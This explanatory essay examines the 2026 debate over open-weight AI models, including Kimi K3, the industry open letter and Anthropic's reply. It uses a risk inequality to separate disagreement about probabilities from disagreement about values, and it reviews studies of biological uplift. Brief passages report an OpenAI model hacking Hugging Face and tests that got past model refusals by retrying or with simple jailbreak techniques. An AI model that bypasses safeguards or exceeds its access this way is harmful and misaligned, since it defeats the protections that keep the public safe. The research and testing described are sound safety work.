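# Do open-source and safety advocates disagree about probabilities or about values?

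## The dispute over open-weight models and who takes which side

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through the developer's service. People who build, study and regulate AI have argued for years over whether developers should release their most capable models openly. Openness advocates think they generally should. Safety advocates, whose main concern is catastrophe from AI through misuse or loss of human control, tend to be warier of open release, although many do not oppose it. In July 2026 the argument became a dispute over American policy, after a Chinese company announced an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones.

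It is hard to tell from the outside whether the two groups expect different things to happen, or expect much the same things and care about different ones. Better evidence ought to bring them closer in the first case but would do little in the second.

### What a developer gives away

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that determine how it responds to whatever a user types. Training sets them, at great expense. A developer that publishes the weights gives away the result of that training, though usually not the data or all the code behind it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) avoid the common phrase "open-source AI" in *Beyond the Binary* because open source traditionally means that outsiders can see everything and rebuild it, which most "open" models do not allow. The weights are still enough to run the model and to change it. Some models need specialised hardware,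 while others fit on a personal device.

With closed access, as in ChatGPT or Claude, a user sends a prompt to the company's service and gets a response back, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains. The weights never leave the company, so the company can watch what people ask and refuse to serve them.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples so that it behaves differently. It is cheap, and much of the appeal of open weights is that a business or laboratory can fine-tune a model for its own task without sending data to anyone. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety behaviour. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, warned in 2024 that people with direct access to weights could strip out content filters and similar protections. Users can even do this by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning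 weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change.

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer detect misuse, fix flaws in its safeguards, control who has access, or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of a newer Chinese model between 64% and 100% of the time.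 The same techniques failed against the safeguarded models of Anthropic, the closed developer where the researchers work. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* found thousands of versions of advanced models with every guardrail deliberately removed on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

Licence terms do not help much either. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

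Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of model weights once they release them, or that modified versions are hard to trace. The companies that campaigned for open weights in July 2026 conceded both points in writing. The two sides disagree about how much these facts matter, given the benefits of open release and what a world without it would look like.

### July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in the middle of the month. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Moonshot claimed that K3 beat every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand so exceeded the company's computing capacity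 that it stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, which it had promised by 27 July, so most of the political argument took place before anyone outside the company could download them.

Besides K3, the hacking of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model also made the debate urgent, according to *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026). That incident gave people who distrust the big developers a fresh example of their own to cite.

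On 20 July 2026 the news site Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were again looking for ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report, describes the earlier efforts. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have cut off their access to American technology without a government licence. Security agencies considered publishing warnings. The White House considered an order that would have let companies use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for leaked data. Commerce also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, but officials worried about innovation stopped them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes the similar measures under discussion in July 2026 as a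 mixture of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings that would stop short of a ban. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories in early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and has since reached about 270. They include Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, held back at first and signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

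The signatories argue that AI can follow the path of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. They say open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. Open weights also create competition among model developers, chip makers and cloud companies, and let customers keep their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need comparable models, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that a closed developer might miss or hide. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask Washington to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, to support shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open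 models. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique that lawmakers should not confuse with theft.

Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post titled *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

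Amodei described two fears. The larger is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. This fear doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that nobody outside an army ever sees. The smaller fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be misaligned. Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier here, because guardrails are hard to apply and a release can't be undone. But keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

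Amodei made three proposals in place of a ban:

- The US should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop the smuggling of them.
- It should crack down on "industrial-scale" distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release, eventually with China taking part.

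Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customer control. The open disagreement was over whether openness makes safeguards easier to develop and whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, which Amodei doubted, especially in biology.

Washington has not settled the matter. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, and that purchasing restrictions and technical defences were being used instead. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

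### More than two camps

Companies that want open models were on one side of July's dispute, but safety advocates who want to ban them are hard to find. Scott Alexander, a blogger in the circle of people worried about superintelligence, asks in his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* who leads the campaign against open weights, and finds that nobody admits to it. Most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, and Alexander knows of none that makes the issue central. An anonymous source close to the government told Axios that a leading laboratory or one of its allies privately proposes a ban on open models every three to five months. This single account may be accurate, but no organisation has defended such a proposal in public.

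Alexander is also neutral, despite expecting criminals to use open models for hacking and perhaps for small biological attacks. Alexander expects the government to clamp down after that, and thinks safety advocates would waste their influence by demanding a ban beforehand. An AI takeover might come without any warning disaster, so Alexander would save the influence for preventing one. Alexander also accepts the openness advocates' main point, that open weights are the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user.

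Some people want restrictions that depend on the model. Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, propose tiers of release, with more openness for models whose developers can demonstrate safety. An article in Tech Policy Press goes further and calls for outlawing open models that fail a safety assessment. It argues that the ban could be enforced because most users get open models through Hugging Face or large cloud companies, which American law can reach. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is similar, but how similar is unclear because Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails. Alexander likewise calls Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the company praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

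Others worry more about the frontier, the most advanced development, which happens mostly inside closed companies. On 28 July, one day after Amodei's reply, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Amodei signed it, and so did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, whose company had just signed the letter for open weights. The two letters are compatible because open models lag behind the frontier, so someone who fears what comes next may care far more about the leading companies. As Alexander remarks, nobody yet knows how to align AI (make it reliably do what people intend), so hobbyists would not be upsetting a situation that the big companies have under control.

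Some safety researchers need open models. AISI has a team whose work depends partly on access to weights, because some questions about what happens inside a model cannot be answered just by prompting it. EleutherAI and Goodfire, which both study the inner workings of models, signed the July letter. Some people whose greatest worry is takeover argue that open releases reduce that risk, other things being equal, because they speed up safety research and show the public what AI can do. The safety researcher Stephen Casper calls powerful open models wonderful, terrible and inevitable in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, and wants the field to concentrate on managing them. Casper says offenders already favour open models for making sexual images of children, because the models run offline, where no one can moderate them.

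Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, starts from safety advocates' premises but sides with openness advocates. Hedlin argues that Chinese models will spread whatever America does, so the US government should commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safer American ones.

Institutions do not always fall clearly on one side either. Shortly before OpenAI signed the letter, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". In China, Xi Jinping used a July speech to call for open source and sharing, and also for AI that is secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

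### How far open models trail closed ones

Much of the argument depends on how long open models take to match the capabilities of closed ones. If the best closed model can do something dangerous today, that lag is roughly how long people have to prepare before anyone can download a model that can do the same.

The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which took the best open model on 3 December and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. Epoch AI, a research group, measured general ability in May with its own index, and Lee and Barry did the same for hacking in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI ran its own hacking tests in July. *How far behind are open models?*, from May, draws on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with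 secret ones.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Lee and Barry | October | Hacking, composite index (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking, 70 short tasks (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
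| AISI | July | Hacking, long simulated attacks on a network (GLM-5.2) | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The figures differ because they measure different things. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but that lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones. AISI's long attacks require sustained planning over 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the open models stalled earlier on them than their results on short tasks would suggest. AISI is less confident in that comparison because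 it rests on fewer tests. All these measurements leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap between open models and the true frontier is larger than any of them.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing in general. The gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest overall gap in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

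Open models have become powerful in absolute terms. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave only trusted defenders access. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release.

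### What would change someone's mind

People can agree on the lag and still draw different conclusions from it. Alexander, thinking of AI takeover, finds about six months reassuring because, if the closed developers have learned to make AI safe by then, their models can warn everyone and help prepare. AISI, thinking of hospitals and companies that must repair their computer systems, calls four to seven months a short window. A better measurement of the lag probably wouldn't change either view much.

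A crux is a belief that, if changed, would also change a person's position on the policy. Amodei's reply points to a possible one. Amodei wrote that testing, not a decision made in advance, should show whether open models pose extra risk, which suggests that Amodei would accept a release if the test results were good. The letter's signatories claim that open models help defenders, and that might be a crux for some of them. Others would want open weights even if attackers gained more than defenders, because they think people should own the tools they depend on.

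People can disagree about releasing a model because they expect different outcomes or because they value those outcomes differently. Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding whether a company should release a certain model. Ana thinks the release adds one chance in a thousand of a deadly epidemic, and Ben thinks it adds one in a billion. If each would come to the other's conclusion after accepting the other's estimate, they disagree about what will happen, and a good enough study could settle it. Now suppose they both estimate one in a million. Ana thinks no benefit could justify that risk, while Ben thinks cheaper medicine and freedom from a few powerful companies are worth it. No study of epidemics would settle this disagreement, because it is about what matters.

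Statements in this dispute usually mix predictions with value judgements. Alexander writes that open weights could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and living as "corporate serfs". This is partly a forecast about how companies will treat people who depend on their AI, and partly a judgement that such dependence would be bad even if the companies treated everyone well.

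## How to tell a disagreement about probabilities from one about values

The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, and thought moral arguments usually involve both. Science can normally settle a disagreement in belief, which may help resolve the disagreement in attitude. But people who agree on all the facts may still be in conflict, according to an Oxford University Press summary of Stevenson's conclusion. To find out which sort of disagreement two people have about open weights, it helps to list everything their verdicts depend on and then change one item at a time.

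### The decision as an inequality

Someone who judges a release by weighing what speaks for it against what speaks against it should favour it if

**B + qA + L > w·p·D**

B is the ordinary benefit of release, such as cheaper software or a hospital being able to keep patient records on its own machines. A gatekeeper is a company or government that decides who may use a capable model and for what. The term q is how much release lowers the chance that a gatekeeper abuses that power, and A is how bad the abuse would be. L is the value a person places on openness apart from its effects.

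On the other side, p is the added chance of catastrophe, D is the size of the catastrophe, and w is any extra weight a person gives to catastrophe. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 10 if w = 1, or a certain loss of 100 if w = 10.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk that open release adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose. If a criminal could do the same damage with a closed model or a search engine, the probability of added harm from open release is small, even if the model looks alarming.

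Measuring p is harder than testing the model as published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the most dangerous version that a well-resourced person could make by fine-tuning. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework jointly. It also makes the acceptable level of danger depend on society's defences, such as whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check what customers order, so whether a given model is tolerable could change from year to year.

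Open release can strengthen those defences, because defenders get the model too. If this effect were large enough, p would be negative, and people most afraid of catastrophe would have the most reason to want the release. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter come close to this position when they call openness a possible route to AI safety.

The probabilities are p and q, and evidence bears directly on them, while L and w are values. B, A and D involve both facts and values. For example, how many people an epidemic would kill is a factual question, but how bad those deaths would be compared with a century of dictatorship is a value judgment. To avoid this complication, the examples below give everyone the same B, A and D.

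The inequality also treats release as a yes-or-no choice, though developers have more options. Tse and colleagues think the useful question is often which channel to use. Z.AI, for example, gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. A person could work out the balance for each option and choose the best one, but the yes-or-no version is enough to show where two people disagree.

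### A pair who differ about probabilities

We can now give Ana and Ben, who were deciding whether a company should release a model, more detailed opinions. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. Both put the ordinary benefits at B = 10. Both think a catastrophe and a serious abuse of power would be equally bad, so A = D = 10,000.

| | p | q | L | w | For release | Against | Balance |
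|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (openness advocate) | 0.05% | 0.2% | 5 | 1 | 10 + 20 + 5 = 35 | 5 | +30 |
| Ana (safety advocate) | 1.2% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 10 + 5 + 0 = 15 | 120 | −105 |

Ben would release the model and Ana would not. The swap test gives each of them the other's probabilities and keeps their values the same. With Ana's p and q, Ben has 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 in favour and 120 against, a balance of −100. With Ben's p and q, Ana has 10 + 20 + 0 = 30 in favour and 5 against, a balance of +25. Both change their minds, so their disagreement is about probabilities. Their values differ slightly, since Ben gives openness five points for its own sake and Ana gives it none, but five points are too few to change either verdict.

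If Ben and Ana exchange only p, Ben goes to −85 and Ana to +10, so both still reverse. If they exchange only q, Ben stays in favour at +15 and Ana stays against at −90. The danger of catastrophe is therefore a crux for both of them, while the danger of abused power isn't one for either. Even if one of them completely won an argument about whether big AI companies are trustworthy, neither would change their vote.

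Economists have made this kind of substitution in real disputes. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, called for sharp, immediate cuts in emissions. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) found that this conclusion depended decisively on a discount rate near zero, which gives costs and benefits far in the future almost as much weight as those today. Under different discounting assumptions, the case for extreme immediate action no longer held. How much to discount the future is at least partly a question of value, so two economists could accept the same forecast of climate damage and still recommend different policies.

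### A pair who differ about values

Carla, an openness advocate, has the same probabilities as Ben but values openness highly for its own sake (L = 150). Dev, a safety advocate, has the same probabilities as Ana but gives catastrophe ten times its ordinary weight (w = 10).

| | Balance with own probabilities | Balance with the other's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Carla (L = 150, w = 1) | 180 − 5 = +175 | 165 − 120 = +45 |
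| Dev (L = 0, w = 10) | 15 − 1,200 = −1,185 | 30 − 50 = −20 |

This time, Carla would still release the model and Dev would still withhold it if they traded probabilities. If they traded values instead, both would reverse their decisions, and Carla would end up at −20 and Dev at +45.

A debate between Carla and Dev might sound just like one between Ben and Ana. Carla would quote the same low estimate of the risk as Ben, Dev would quote the same high one as Ana, and they would attack each other's studies. Neither Carla nor Dev would act on a better study, though an audience could easily conclude that they needed one. The audience would see the difference only if someone asked Carla what she would do supposing Dev's estimate were correct.

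### Break-even probabilities

The swap test only tries out two sets of estimates, and the truth may be somewhere else. A more general approach is to work out the value of p at which each person's verdict turns from yes to no. Setting the two sides of the inequality equal and solving for p gives

**break-even p = (B + qA + L) / (w·D)**

If each person keeps their own q, the break-even probability is 35 / 10,000 (0.35%) for Ben, 15 / 10,000 (0.15%) for Ana, 180 / 10,000 (1.8%) for Carla and 15 / 100,000 (0.015%) for Dev. Each of them favours release if p is below their figure.

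Now suppose a study measured p and everybody believed the result. Pairing each openness advocate among the four people with each safety advocate gives the following.

| Pair | Both would release | They would still disagree | Both would withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Ana | p below 0.15% | 0.15% to 0.35% | p above 0.35% |
| Carla and Dev | p below 0.015% | 0.015% to 1.8% | p above 1.8% |
| Ben and Dev | p below 0.015% | 0.015% to 0.35% | p above 0.35% |
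| Carla and Ana | p below 0.15% | 0.15% to 1.8% | p above 1.8% |

Ben and Ana would probably end up agreeing. Ana would adopt Ben's position if the study found his figure of 0.05%, and Ben would adopt Ana's if it found her 1.2%. But a finding of 0.25% would leave Ben in favour and Ana against, even though they would then have the same p. Most of that remaining disagreement is about abuse of power. If they also agreed on q, the range in which they disagreed would shrink to 0.05 percentage points, which is the whole effect of Ben's L of 5.

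The top of Carla and Dev's range of disagreement is 120 times the bottom, and both of their estimates fall inside it. Evidence could still change their minds, but Carla would give way only if the risk turned out to be higher than Dev thinks it is, and Dev only if it turned out to be lower than Carla thinks it is. Their disagreement is about values only over the range of probabilities that anyone in the room considers likely, since Carla would also oppose release if it were certain to cause a catastrophe.

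The mixed pairs are perhaps the most realistic. Under the swap test, Ben changes his position when paired with Dev (−100), but Dev keeps his (−20). A study that found a high risk could therefore bring them to agree, but one that confirmed Ben's estimate would not. For Carla and Ana, only a finding of low risk can produce agreement. This makes a call for more research less neutral than it sounds. Dev can support every proposed study in good conscience, knowing that no result in the expected range would change his position, while each study could change Ben's.

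American regulators use break-even reasoning when they can't put a number on the benefits of a rule. They ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost. RAND, a research organisation, used this approach to analyse a rule about travel documents at American land borders, with a model of terrorism losses. The approach is useful in the dispute over open weights because a person can state their break-even probability without knowing p. Ben can say, without any expertise in biology, that he would accept an added risk of one in a thousand but not one in a hundred.

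Without such a number, people can't use a measurement of p to decide what to do. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly says that companies and regulators must fix a stable threshold of tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk analysis. Tse and colleagues expect actors to reach different conclusions about the same model, partly because some actors tolerate more risk than others.

They also warn that small additions to risk can build up over many releases, even when each looks acceptable. At Ben's estimate of 0.05% each, twenty independent releases would carry about a 1% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. Ben would accept this if each release brought its own benefits of 35 points. Someone who wanted to cap total risk regardless of the benefits would reject it, and the inequality does not describe that person's reasoning.

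### Counting disagreements and weighing them

Another way to sort disagreements doesn't require anyone to fill in a formula. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. The models sorted each guest's premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. A clash counted as a root if it did not depend on another clash in the same pair.

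On existential risk from AI, 40.1% of the roots of disagreement were causal claims, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were claims about present facts, and only 11.1% were value judgements. One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people overstate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually and whether anyone could recover from a failure. In a small sample of arguments about AI companions, a third of the clashes concerned values.

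This is weaker support than it looks for the hope that evidence could settle the dispute over open weights. The podcast guests were mostly arguing about how dangerous AI is, which is largely a factual question. Two people can agree on that and still disagree about what to release.

Counting premises also leaves out how much each one matters. Carla and Dev differ on p, q, L and w. Half of these are probabilities, but correcting both changes neither verdict. A single difference over values can decide the outcome even when there are more differences over facts. It is easy to miss because people often leave their values unsaid. In the podcast arguments, 42.5% of the value judgements were implicit, and the language models had to infer them from the rest of what the guest said.

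### When choices do not reveal beliefs

The swap test requires knowing p and w separately. Campaigners may exaggerate when asked about them, and their choices may reveal only the product of the two, because p and w appear in the inequality only multiplied together.

Suppose a new safety advocate, Eva, thinks that p is 0.12% and gives catastrophe ten times its ordinary weight, while Ana thinks p is 1.2% and gives it no extra weight. If they agree on everything else, both have a balance of −105. Their balances would stay equal if the benefits changed, so they would vote the same way on every release with this level of risk. Then a study shows that p is really 0.05%. Ana's balance rises to +10 and she supports the release, but Eva's rises only to −35 and she still opposes it because of the extra weight she gives catastrophe.

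Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined in 1990. The standard theory, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, derives a single set of probabilities from a person's preferences by assuming that an outcome is worth the same to them whatever state the world is in. Without that assumption, more than one set of probabilities fits the same preferences. Suppose a person values an action by multiplying the probability P(s) of each possible state of the world s by the utility U(s) of the action's outcome in that state, then adding the products. If we replace P(s) with a different probability Q(s), positive in the same states, and replace U(s) with U(s)·P(s)/Q(s), every product stays the same, so a person with the new probabilities and utilities will make exactly the same choices.

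Someone who pays a lot for health insurance may think that illness is likely, or that money will matter far more to them when they are ill. Similarly, if Dev turns down a bet that would pay him well in the event of an AI-assisted epidemic, he may not believe his own forecast, or he may think the winnings would be of little use to him during the epidemic.

One can ask people to forecast something smaller, such as how well beginners will do on laboratory tasks with help from a model, where the result won't change what a prize is worth. One can also ask for break-even probabilities directly, before anyone knows what a study will find. Neither method is foolproof, because people risk nothing by giving hypothetical answers. If Ana accepted a measured risk of 0.05% and then said she had always given catastrophe ten times its ordinary weight, she might be telling the truth about values she had never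 needed to state, or she might have settled on her conclusion first. Her claim would be much easier to judge if she had written down her break-even probability before the risk was measured.

### Agreement for opposed reasons

People can agree on a policy while disagreeing about both what it will do and what would be good, because the two disagreements can cancel out. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country with old traditions, across a river from a rich and fast-growing one. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge. Some expect it to bring in so many foreign goods that the old way of life disappears, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life and expect only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and argues that it gives an outside organisation no reason to build the bridge.

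Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Both are at least 85% sure of winning. They can't both be right, and if they shared a belief about who was likely to win, at least one would refuse to fight. The average of their utilities is −2 whoever wins, so an observer who gave them equal weight would prefer no duel, whatever each man's chance of winning.

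The same thing can happen with open weights. Suppose Dev comes to think that p is only 0.02% and adopts Carla's original estimate of q. He then narrowly favours release, at +10, despite his heavy weight on catastrophe. Carla accepts Dev's old probabilities and still favours release, at +45, so the two now agree. But an observer who averaged their probabilities and their values would have p = 0.61%, q = 0.125%, L = 75 and w = 5.5, which gives a balance of −238. Dev approves because he thinks the risk is tiny, whereas Carla thinks it is large but is willing to accept it. Anyone who suspects that Carla is right about the risk and Dev is right about how much it matters should be very worried by their agreement.

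Gilboa and colleagues propose that society should have to follow a unanimous judgment only when people also agree on the probabilities. Formally, if everyone is indifferent between two options and agrees on the chances of each outcome under both, society should be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted combination of individual probabilities and its utilities are a weighted combination of individual utilities.

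According to *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), the reason for treating the two differently is that tastes can't be wrong, whereas if two people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken. It is plausible that a preference between wine and beer can't be wrong. This is less obvious for Dev's w and Carla's L, which are views about how to treat other people, and many philosophers would say that such views can be wrong too.

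Agreement on probabilities isn't always trustworthy either. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white will say odd, because the other person probably drew black. If both say odd, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is two and they are both wrong. They would correct themselves as soon as they told each other what they drew. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the rule of Gilboa and colleagues, which can commit society to a shared preference that everyone would drop after pooling their private information. An AI company with unpublished test results and an intelligence agency with classified reports could likewise agree about the safety of a release,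 then change their minds if they shared what they knew.

The clearest real case of the two sides agreeing for different reasons came in July 2026, when the signatories of the open letter and Amodei both rejected a ban. The signatories argued that open weights help defenders and competition, while Amodei objected that a ban would miss the attackers. In his post for Anthropic, Amodei also explains that the company is particularly worried about biology because a capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

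The inequality shows how someone can oppose both a release and a ban. Ana thinks releasing the model would bring 15 points of benefit and 120 points of expected harm, so she wouldn't release it. Suppose someone else has already released it, and a ban would destroy all the benefits but prevent only a fraction f of the harm. Ana should support the ban only if 120 × f is more than 15, which means it has to prevent more than an eighth of the harm. If she agrees with Amodei that f is close to zero, she will vote against the ban with Ben and Carla, without changing her view of the danger.

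Mongin doesn't think that spurious agreement undermines democracy, and Congress may reasonably note that nearly the whole industry opposes a ban. But the agreement could end quickly. If tests showed that open models helped attackers much more than defenders, the signatories would lose one of their main arguments, but Amodei's objection would still stand. If the government found a way to keep dangerous models from attackers as well as from businesses, Amodei's objection would no longer apply, while the signatories would have as much reason to oppose the ban as they do now.

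## How much AI helps people make biological weapons, and what open release adds

Ana thought that releasing a certain model would add 1.2% to the chance of catastrophe, and Ben thought it would add 0.05%. Nobody can observe such a number directly, so for biological weapons people estimate it in steps. They start with biological uplift, which is how much better people do at biological tasks with an AI model than with the internet alone. Next they estimate how many people would use their new ability to try to start an epidemic, how many of those people police or suppliers would stop, and how many of the remaining attacks would fail. Finally, they subtract anything an attacker could have done without the release.

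Most of the experiments are about the first link.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest experiment on how much AI helps people with hands-on biology work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The people who judged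 the results did not know who had used AI.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

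Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing the three core tasks, the same analysis gave a ratio between 0.69 and 2.35. If 6.6% of beginners complete those tasks with the internet alone, between 4.6% and 15.5% would complete them with AI. Ben could accept the low end of that range and Ana the high end without either contradicting the trial.

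"No significant difference" is therefore a weak finding. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, such as a fivefold or tenfold improvement, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

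There were also signs of an effect that didn't show up in the final results. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group. More time might have turned some of that progress into successes. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

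### Bad advice or unpractised hands

Some people thought the result confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and which is hard to learn from text. If they are right, even much better models will give beginners limited help. Others thought the models of 2025 just weren't good enough yet.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. Their analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that builds biology tests for AI models. It looked closely at one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any work by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis had counted 56 of those as choosing correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several options,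 including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people ended up with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

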